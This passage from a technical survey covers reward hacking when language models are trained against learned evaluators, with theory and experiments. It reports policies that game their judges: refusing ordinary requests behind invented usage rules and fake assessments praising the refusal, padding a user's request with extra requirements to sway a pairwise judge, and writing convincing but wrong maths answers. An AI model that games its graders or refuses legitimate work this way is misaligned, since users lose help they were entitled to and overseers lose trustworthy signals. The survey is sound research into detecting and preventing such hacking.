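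The value of b is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing b by ten. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, in which the policy can take any distribution and the evaluator never changes, but real training often stops well short of that point.

Training can still find rare grading errors quickly. If one output in a thousand is a worthless answer that the grader overrates, a round of 8,192 outputs contains about eight of them. Suppose one scores 0.3 higher than the seven sound answers in its group. GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.47 and each sound answer −0.35. The advantages would be the same if the gap were 0.003, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

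### When low error gives no protection

The worked case shows that a low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. The evaluator's average error on the starting policy's answers is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet at the weakest penalty, the policy ends up with a true value of about 0.02 when 0.7 was available, a shortfall that theorists call regret.

A low enough average error before training guarantees a low average error after it. If scores run from 0 to 1, the formula can multiply an output's probability by at most exp(1/b), so the average error after training is at most exp(1/b) times the average error before. At b = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000. To guarantee an average error below 0.01 after training, the error before training would have to be below about one in 2.2 million. At b = 0.05 the factor is 485 million. No realistic test set could confirm errors that small. The bound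 covers the worst case, though, and an evaluator whose errors are spread evenly over good and bad outputs would do far better than the bound.

The likelihood of very large errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, for which very large values are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed errors, for which they are rare but not negligible. It proves that if the errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty leads to policies of arbitrarily high true value. It also proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite being no more useful than the starting model.

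The second result relies on the KL penalty staying small when a policy makes a very rare output much more likely. Suppose an output with a starting probability of one in a million scores 1,000, while ordinary outputs score about 1. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average score. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, so at b = 0.1 the penalty is less than 0.01. The other 99% of the policy's outputs are no better than before.

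Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. A judge that scores from 0 to 10 can't have heavy tails at all. But the theorem's guarantee of arbitrarily high true value under light-tailed error requires that true value has no upper limit. In the worked case, true value can't exceed 0.7, and the policy gets worse even though no error exceeds 1. A bounded scale therefore rules out the extreme failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, but not the ordinary deterioration in the worked case.

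### When a proxy reward can't be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal treatment of whether a developer could optimize some imperfect evaluator without this risk. It compares a proxy reward, which is used in training, with the true reward. The pair is hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise, increasing the proxy can never decrease the true reward.

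Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms, but the owner prefers the opposite, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen isn't hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

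That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean the attic half the time and otherwise clean nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores them 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

This is an instance of a general theorem. A proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the possible policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem applies when the set of policies includes every random mixture of actions, or even a small region of that space. It still holds when the set is limited to policies that already do well on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones.

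An evaluator can fail this condition even with perfect static accuracy, meaning complete agreement with the correct labels on a fixed test set. Suppose three answers have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the evaluator scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. It orders every pair correctly. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average score of 0.6 and a true value of 0.5. A policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% averages 0.55 on both. The evaluator therefore ranks the first policy higher, although the second has the higher true value. Avoiding every such reversal requires the differences between scores to be correct as well as their order, and ordinary accuracy tests don't check those differences.

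The result reverses for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, a non-constant proxy exists that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. However, a developer who doesn't know the true reward has no way to recognize such a proxy.

It's unclear which theorem better describes a language model. Both assume a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A model with a length limit can satisfy this if the state includes all the text so far. The impossibility theorem also assumes that the set of policies has some volume in the space of all distributions. A network with billions of parameters can represent only a thin slice of that space, because there are vastly more possible texts than parameters. Skalse and colleagues didn't fully settle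 such cases. They gave one infinite set of policies without volume for which a proxy is unhackable, and another for which the same proxy is hackable.

They also warned that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a pair as hackable because of policies that training might never reach, and it treats an undiscovered good policy with a low score as seriously as a bad policy with a high one. Their conclusion that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" means harmful optimization is possible, and they noted that developers had usually avoided it in practice.

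*Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposed a definition closer to practice. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy, which excludes proxies that nobody would use. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true value than the reference policy. The evaluator in the worked case meets both conditions because its scores have a correlation of 0.99 with true value before training, and the policy that maximizes them gives only worthless answers.

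### Why an accurate evaluator can teach slowly

The results so far concern where training can lead, while *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how fast it gets there. An evaluator's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but learning also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues measure that spread with reward variance, the variance of an evaluator's scores on outputs the policy is likely to produce.

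They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the evaluator's scores raised to the power −1/3. This bound holds for the true reward as well as for the evaluator's scores. Suppose two evaluators rank sound answers above poor ones, but the first scores them 0.70 and 0.20 and the second 0.70 and 0.69. If sound and poor answers are equally common, the second evaluator's variance is 2,500 times smaller, and the lower bound on training time is about 14 times larger.

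A second theorem shows that, from any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it gives a very high score to one particularly good output. The policy soon produces that output most of the time, so it matters little that the model misorders nearly all the others.

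According to a third theorem, the best evaluator depends on the policy. An evaluator that gives distinct scores to one policy's outputs may give nearly identical scores to another's, so a ranking of evaluators that ignores the policy can mislead developers choosing an evaluator.

All three theorems assume exact gradients, while real training estimates them from samples. The second and third also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output. A neural network shares its parameters across outputs, so changing the probability of one output also changes the probabilities of others.

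To test whether the conclusions hold without these assumptions, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. One of the evaluators ranked outputs exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. The table covers four of the seven rewards they compared, and they measured accuracy on outputs the policy produced before training.

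| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on outputs from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Perfect ranking with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

Training with the evaluator that had compressed differences raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through the training prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward itself. Across all the rewards tested, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore matters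 more as training continues, and developers who test evaluators only in short runs may choose the wrong one.

The theorems concern updates proportional to the reward, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This magnifies small differences, which should reduce the problem for an evaluator that always gives the same score to the same text. Razin and colleagues nevertheless report that their theory's implications hold in experiments with GRPO. If the judge is noisy, the division magnifies the noise too. When the expected scores of two outputs differ by 0.01 and each grade has a standard deviation of 0.1, most of the magnified difference is noise.

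In the worked case, low variance would provide some accidental protection. Once training has removed the poor answers, nearly everything the policy writes is sound and scores 0.7. The only exceptions are worthless outputs that score 1.0. Because these are rare, the variance is tiny, and an ordinary update would reinforce them slowly. But GRPO reinforces them at full strength whenever one appears in a group.

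### Can an overseer stay ahead of the policy?

Before developers began training generative judges with reinforcement learning, alignment researchers were already debating whether an overseer can withstand attacks from the model it grades. The hopeful argument is that the overseer can be more capable than the model, and may be able to read the model's reasoning and notice a plan to deceive it. These advantages would have to make up for the defender's usual disadvantage of having to guard every weak point when an attacker needs to find only one.

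One objection is that an exploit doesn't need a plan. A model's reasoning about an unrelated subject might happen to trigger a grading error, and training would then reinforce that reasoning because it scored well. The reasoning would contain no hostile intention for an overseer to find.

The KL formula supports this objection. A worthless answer's final probability depends on its starting probability, its score and the penalty, and no term represents what the policy intended. Under the formula's assumptions, this part of the argument is proven. The formula also shows that a more capable overseer helps only to the extent that it overrates fewer outputs. Access to the model's reasoning remains useful against deliberate deception, but exploits can also arise in other ways.

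Defenders of the hopeful view have replied that training proceeds in small steps, so an overseer that inspects each version of the model could catch an exploit while it is still rare and restart training from an earlier version. An overseer that knows everything the model knows would also block exploits that depend on hidden knowledge.

The first reply has some merit. In the worked case, developers could weaken the penalty gradually and find worthless answers at 4% before they reached 45%. But whoever inspects those answers has to recognize that they are worthless, which the evaluator fails to do, so the inspection needs a different source of judgment, such as human experts or a stronger model. As for the second reply, a training process with enough computing power can find flaws that have nothing to do with hidden knowledge, and nobody has a complete list of the kinds of flaw to rule out.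 It is still unproven whether a capable overseer can stay ahead of the training process.

A stronger pessimistic claim, that a sufficiently capable model can game any fixed evaluator, is false unless qualified. Its proponents offer it as an assumption to support a scheme that trains the model and the evaluator against each other. In one counterexample, a policy can only submit a whole number and a program compares it with a correct answer key, so a wrong number earns no reward however capable the policy is. The finite-set theorem of Skalse and colleagues also allows fixed proxies that are imperfect but unhackable.

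The claim is more plausible for open-ended writing, because developers fit the evaluator to a limited number of judgments, and a more capable policy can produce many more kinds of text than those judgments covered. But the claim assumes capability is a single scale. An evaluator might be better than the policy at checking arithmetic and worse at resisting flattery, in which case it would have no overall lead to maintain.

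Critics of current practice also argue against fixing exploits one at a time. A language model has so many possible outputs that people can't find every way to earn an undeserved reward, and growing computing power lets training try more of them each year. They add that a policy can obtain as many grades as the developer is willing to compute, while the evaluator learns what people want from a limited supply of human labels. In their view, even training the evaluator against the policy only postpones the problem.

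Suppose the worthless answers in the worked case consist of ten exploits, each with a starting probability of one in 10,000, and developers fix nine of them. At b = 0.05, the worthless share falls from 45% to 7%, so the repairs are well worth making. At b = 0.03, it falls only from 98% to 81%, because the policy still uses the one remaining exploit in most of its outputs.

One part of the critics' case therefore follows exactly from the formula. As the penalty approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, so a single exploit that scores above every sound answer is enough to ruin the policy. The rest of their case is conjecture, including the claims that developers can never find all the important exploits and that optimization will keep growing stronger faster than developers can respond. The critics accept that the limit may be far away and that better-designed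 checks could prevent many of the exploits now appearing.

### What a changing evaluator would alter

The KL formula and the theorems of Skalse and colleagues compare policies under a fixed reward function, but developers can update the evaluator during training. For example, they can add newly discovered exploits to its training data, which can reverse the damage from those exploits. If an update lowered the score of the worthless answers from 1.0 to 0.2, their share at b = 0.05 would fall from 45% to less than one in ten million once training reached its new optimum.

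The policy then moves toward whichever outputs the new evaluator overrates. The theory does not guarantee that each round leaves fewer or smaller errors than the last. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often stabilize the blind spots they share.

Another objection to training the evaluator and the policy against each other is that the evaluator starts with a limited set of examples of good behavior, and many different standards fit those examples. The policy can keep producing bad outputs that look good, but someone still has to label them as bad. Without new information about what people want, training could produce a standard that fits every original example but differs from the one the developers intended.

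A changing evaluator also makes training harder to reconstruct. If the average score is 0.8 at both step 500 and step 1,000, the outputs may still have improved, because the evaluator may have become stricter. Scores can also rise because the evaluator became more lenient. To find out why the policy acquired a habit, an auditor would need the version of the evaluator in use when the habit appeared and the outputs it graded.

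## Experiments that train a model against a learned evaluator

The theory explains what happens when an evaluator overrates certain outputs, but nobody knows in advance which outputs a real evaluator will overrate or how long a policy will take to find them. Researchers therefore train policies against real evaluators and track the quality of the outputs. People can't grade enough outputs to measure quality at every stage of many training runs, so most of these experiments use another model to grade them.

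### The reference-judge design

In these experiments, a large model called the reference judge grades a set of outputs. Developers train a smaller evaluator on those grades, then train a policy on the evaluator's rewards. The reference judge also scores the policy's outputs at successive stages of training, but these scores never affect the reward. If the evaluator's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall, the policy is hacking the evaluator.

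The reference judge replaces the people who label outputs in ordinary training. It can label hundreds of thousands of outputs cheaply, so researchers can repeat an experiment with evaluators of different sizes or with different amounts of data. The conclusions depend on the assumption that the reference judge's score is an output's true quality.

### The first fitted curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* established this design at OpenAI in 2022. The reference judge, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The evaluators were scalar reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

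The researchers optimized against each evaluator with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's parameters, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the policy's usual output. The KL divergence between the two distributions is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

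With both methods, the reference score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in reference score:

- best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces that improvement. Both depend on the evaluator. The formulas imply that the best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

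The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the evaluator's own scores. So in this setting they could predict the damage from over-optimization better than they could predict those scores, which are what a developer would see on the reward curve.

Larger evaluators and more training data both raised the peak. Evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four passes through the same data were no better than one, but four times as much new data helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one. It reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence, with about the same gap between the evaluator's and the reference judge's scores. This is mildly reassuring about more capable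 policies, although the comparison covers only two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is weak evidence of what is safe for the other.

Random grading noise can't easily explain why the reference score falls. Suppose an evaluator's score equals the reference score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the reference score. Selecting outputs that the evaluator scores 2 points above average would raise the reference score by 1 point on average, because noise accounts for half of the apparent advantage. Stronger selection would still raise the reference score, but more slowly than the evaluator's score. The observed decline means the errors have some other form, such as a concentration in unusual outputs that the policy reaches only after a lot of optimization.

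### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clean formula for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If an evaluator learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

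√(min(log M, K))

Their derivation treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the others. The best of N such draws lies at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so the data limit the gain no matter how developers use them. A separate argument limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies.

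The formula implies severe diminishing returns. In its simplest form, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Each doubling of the data justifies increasing K by about 0.69, and a policy that moves further than the data support risks exploiting the evaluator's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judge. They trained scalar evaluators with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and recorded the highest reference score that best-of-n selection could reach. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the figure was about 95% to 96%.

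The evidence for taking the square root is weaker than it appears from these figures. For the smallest evaluator with clean labels, log M explained 99.0% of the variation and its square root explained 99.2%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The results for the two larger evaluators did favor the square root when the labels were clean.

Aouad and colleagues also tested a version that reweights the sampled responses with the exponential formula for the KL-optimal policy, but didn't train a policy. Both methods choose among responses that the starting model already writes. Training can move a policy toward text that would almost never appear in 8,192 samples from the starting model, and the most damaging exploits might be in that text.

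### Evaluators that reason before they grade

The experiments described so far used scalar reward models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to generative judges, which had done well on fixed tests but had rarely been tested on the outputs of a policy trained against them.

Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored responses from 0 to 9 for a broad mixture of requests, which yielded about 164,000 training examples. The evaluators started from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (1.7B to 14B), and Liu and colleagues trained two kinds:

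- Score-only evaluators learned to output the reference judge's score directly, without writing any reasoning.
- Reasoning evaluators first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores, a step called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the squared-error reward.

Reinforcement learning mainly taught the reasoning evaluators to finish their judgments properly. It reduced the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

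Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. A full run took about 120 hours. Runs with a reasoning evaluator used 64 GPUs, half of them for the evaluator itself. The reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 requests that they hadn't trained on.

The policies hacked every score-only evaluator. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own evaluator, while the reference judge's scores rose at first, then collapsed. Larger evaluators allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14B evaluator didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the Llama policy and the 14B evaluator, and the policy hacked the evaluator at each one.

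The 4B and 8B reasoning evaluators appeared to solve the problem. The policies again approached the maximum score from their own evaluator, but this time the reference judge's scores rose too. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (The 1.7B reasoning evaluator was an exception. Its policies deteriorated under the reference judge, though less than those trained with the 1.7B score-only evaluator.)

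### What the successful policy had learned

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning evaluator. The policy was refusing ordinary requests. Its refusals included a made-up usage rule forbidding the request and text that looked like an independent assessment praising the refusal.

One request was for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful, and the policy declined. In its reasoning, the reference judge treated the invented rule as real and found nothing adversarial in the output, which it scored 9.

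Preliminary experiments had produced similar manipulative outputs, so Liu and colleagues had already marked where each response began and ended and told the judge to score any output crafted to win a high grade as very poor. After finding the new strategy, they rewrote the grading instructions to target it specifically, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) but below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On a set of harder requests, mostly about software and mathematics, it scored 39.1%. The policies that started from Qwen models did worse on this benchmark, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in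 starting models.

A smaller experiment with pairwise grading produced an even stronger exploit. A Llama policy trained with an 8B pairwise reasoning evaluator scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, about level with o3. One of its tactics was to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements and marked down the competing answer for missing them.

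### Agreement didn't predict the outcome

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how well each evaluator agreed with the reference judge on 738 held-out examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table compares this measure of static accuracy with the results of training the policies.

| Evaluator | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
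|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Showed the same hacking pattern |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Showed the same hacking pattern |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The 14B score-only evaluator and the 8B distilled evaluator differ by only 1.5 points in agreement with the reference judge, but training against them produced opposite reference-score curves. The 4B distilled evaluator also led to high reference scores, even though its agreement was lower than the 14B score-only evaluator's.

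The 8B reasoning evaluator without distillation learned from the reference judge's scores by reinforcement learning alone. Its agreement was 86.0, almost the same as the 4B distilled evaluator's 85.9, but the policies trained against it showed the usual signs of hacking. Reasoning before grading was therefore not enough to produce the rising curve.

Rubrics didn't stop the policy from hacking the evaluator either. The reference judge wrote a list of grading criteria for each request, and the 14B score-only evaluator used the list both in its own training and when grading the policy. The rubrics raised an untrained 14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, and the trained evaluator's to 89.7, the highest in the table.

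The length of the evaluator's reasoning also affected the policies trained with it. Liu and colleagues trained 8B evaluators to imitate shorter reasoning from the reference judge. An evaluator that averaged 43 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning had an agreement of 79.9, and its policies showed severe hacking. With about 200 tokens, agreement was 86.0 and the policies did better, but on average they still did worse than those trained with the full evaluator, which used about 980 tokens.

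A developer who selected evaluators by agreement would have chosen the 14B model with rubrics. This does not show whether other tests could predict which flaw a policy will exploit.

### When the measuring instrument fails

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to measure real quality, but the policy they inspected had learned to get high ratings from it by refusing to do what users asked. Their experiment therefore shows that distilled reasoning evaluators produce policies that gpt-oss-120b rates highly, but it can't show that those policies are better.

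The weakness is clearer if an evaluator's score is split into three parts:

evaluator's score = true quality + reference judge's error + evaluator's own error

The reference judge's score consists of the first two parts, so comparing the two scores shows only the evaluator's own error, and any error that both models make cancels out. If the reference judge had also given full marks to the worthless answers in the earlier worked case, both models' scores would have averaged 0.99 at the weakest penalty, for a policy whose true value was 0.02.

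Distillation may make such shared errors more likely. An evaluator that has learned to reason like the reference judge could be vulnerable to the same arguments, so a policy that learns to fool the evaluator would also fool the reference judge. This would explain why the undistilled evaluators led to visible hacking, since a policy could exploit weaknesses that the reference judge didn't share. Liu and colleagues instead conclude that detailed supervision of the evaluator's reasoning may be critical to its effectiveness. Both explanations predict that the reference judge's scores will rise, so those scores don't show which is right.

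When the reference score falls while the evaluator's score rises, this design still provides good evidence that the policy is exploiting an error that the stronger reference judge does not share. A rising reference score is much weaker evidence of improvement unless someone reads the outputs or checks them in another way. Likewise, the decline in the 2022 curves reveals errors specific to the evaluators, but the height of the peaks may be inflated by errors that the reference judge shared.

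### Measuring against known answers

Researchers can avoid this problem by training on questions with known answers and hiding the answers from the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) did this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge was a prompted model, and in the main experiments the same model served as both judge and policy.

In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and the judge accepted or rejected each one. Direct preference optimization then trained the policy to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. A program checked the policy's answers to separate test questions against an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw.

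With Qwen3-4B, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% after two rounds, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Before training, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. In one run, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to 91%.

Zhou also ran a control that rewarded the policy for matching the answer key instead of for gaining the judge's acceptance. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy didn't widen. This suggests that the judge's reward caused the inflation, not the training algorithm.

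The policy's accuracy was low partly because Zhou made it answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, to see what happens when a policy is often wrong. When the same model could reason normally, it answered 84% of a related set of problems correctly, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 points. The danger is greatest on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, partly because the acceptance rate can't exceed 100%. A policy that is right 84% of the time can have a gap of at most 16 points.

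The experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, shows how much the outcome can vary between runs. Zhou trained the model five times, changing only the random seed. The table shows results on 256 test questions after training.

| Run | Accepted by the judge | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 24% |
| 1 | 81% | 23% |
| 2 | 86% | 23% |
| 3 | 60% | 23% |
| 4 | 82% | 25% |
| 5 | 64% | 24% |

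In runs 1, 2 and 4, the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The other two runs showed no such rise. A developer who trained this model only once could easily have got a result like those two and concluded that the judge was safe.

The outputs showed no consistent sign of hacking. In the three hacked Gemma runs, outputs grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. After training, the wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted were shorter on average than before. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

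Judges that played no part in training also accepted these errors. Zhou had other models grade the Qwen policy's answers from before and after the first round of training. The false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge. Even when a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to accept an answer, 55% of wrong answers passed in one run and an average of 65% passed across three runs.

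Using that unanimous verdict as the reward raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%. A 14B Qwen judge outside the panel also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. The policy had learned to make errors that convinced language models in general. These results apply to judges that vote on an answer, not to debate, in which another model argues against it.

### A judge that solves the problem first

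The judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of these problems when it had room to reason and didn't see the policy's answer. Zhou argues that seeing a plausible answer anchors the judge, which then assesses how convincing the answer looks.

Instructing the judge to recompute the solution before grading barely helped, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own final answer before comparing, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. A version that hid the policy's answer from the judge did about as well.

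A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The recomputing judge's false-positive rate was 71.9%, so its solutions can't have been independent of the answers it was shown.

Having the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer also prevented a false appearance of progress when the judge's verdicts were used as the training reward. Across three Qwen runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In three Gemma runs with Qwen3-4B as the judge, it accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers. The policies' accuracy stayed about the same in both sets of runs.

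It also depends on a judge that can do the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a judge select among 16 candidate programs. For an 8B judge, committing to its own solution first reduced the gap between the acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 38 to 23 points. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

A judge that writes its own answer first can easily check whether the policy's answer matches when the answer is a number. It would have no simple rule for comparing two lists of ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, because many different lists could be good. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

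### A case where a learned evaluator worked

Training against a learned evaluator can also produce real improvement. In *RLLM*, a Meta paper that builds on J1, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a policy to solve mathematics problems. They tested it on competition problems with known answers, so they could measure its progress without relying on a judge's scores.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the evaluator started from the much larger Qwen3-32B. To train the evaluator, Whitehouse and colleagues sampled the policy's solutions and had gpt-oss-120b label them as correct or incorrect, which gave 18,774 examples. The evaluator learned from these labels the same way as J1. Without seeing the correct answers, it then graded the policy's solutions to 3,000 problems whose answers a simple program can't check reliably.

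The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five competitions after training with different evaluators.

| Evaluator | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2 |
| Weakest of three scalar reward models (8B) | 29.8 |
| Best of three scalar reward models (7B) | 36.1 |
| Prompted Qwen3-1.7B | 38.8 |
| Prompted gpt-oss-120b | 41.3 |
| Prompted Qwen3-32B | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B trained on another model's solutions | 40.4 to 41.1 |
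| Qwen3-32B trained on the policy's own solutions | 43.4 |

The best evaluator raised accuracy by 8.2 points, while the best scalar reward model raised it by 0.9. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the scalar models were about a quarter of the evaluator's size and hadn't trained on this policy's solutions. But size can't fully explain the gap, since a prompted judge with only 1.7 billion parameters also beat all three scalar models. Accuracy also rose from 15.6% to 18.8% on a set of physics problems, although the policy had trained only on mathematics.

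The learned evaluator outperformed a fixed rule, a program that compared final answers with an answer key. With that program, the policy reached 39.6% when it trained on problems with easily checked answers and 35.7% when it trained on harder-to-check problems, where this kind of program often marks correct answers as wrong.

As in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, an evaluator's performance on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well the policy trained against it would do. Training the evaluator on other models' solutions improved its accuracy on tests drawn from the same kind of data, but the policy did no better than with the untrained Qwen3-32B as evaluator. Training on the policy's own solutions raised the evaluator's accuracy from 70% to 81% but improved the policy by only 1.5 points. The same training barely improved the accuracy of a 1.7B evaluator, and its policy did slightly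 worse than with the prompted version.

The evaluator in RLLM learned from gpt-oss-120b's labels by reinforcement learning alone, much like the undistilled evaluators that policies hacked in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Several differences could explain the better outcome. Mathematical solutions are right or wrong, the evaluator was about 19 times larger than the policy, and it had trained on the policy's own outputs. The policy was also optimized less, since RLLM graded at most about 256,000 outputs in a run, while a full run by Liu and colleagues graded at least 1.2 million. When Whitehouse and colleagues varied only the evaluator's training data, evaluators trained on other models' solutions still raised the policy's accuracy by more than 5 points, so training on the policy's own outputs can't be the whole explanation.

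Whitehouse and colleagues also trained policies on ordinary chat requests, using a prompted Qwen3-1.7B as the evaluator. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by GPT-4o, the policy's win rate rose from 39.2% to 49.2%, compared with 47.2% for a policy trained with the best scalar reward model. On Arena-Hard-V2 creative writing it rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, slightly below the 15.8% reached with one of the scalar models. These results are harder to interpret than the mathematics scores because they depend on a model's judgments. GPT-4.1, which scored the creative writing, also gave 89.6% to a policy that had learned to refuse ordinary requests.

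## Whether tests before training predict what goes wrong

Training a policy can take days, so few developers can do a full run with every evaluator they might use. Most compare evaluators on a fixed test set and pick one that scores high. However, in experiments by Liu and colleagues, evaluators with nearly equal agreement scores led to opposite results.

### What benchmarks for evaluators measure

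A benchmark for evaluators consists of prompts with two or more responses each, and its builders know which response is best. Static accuracy is the share of prompts on which the evaluator picks that response or scores it highest. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes the prompts as covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

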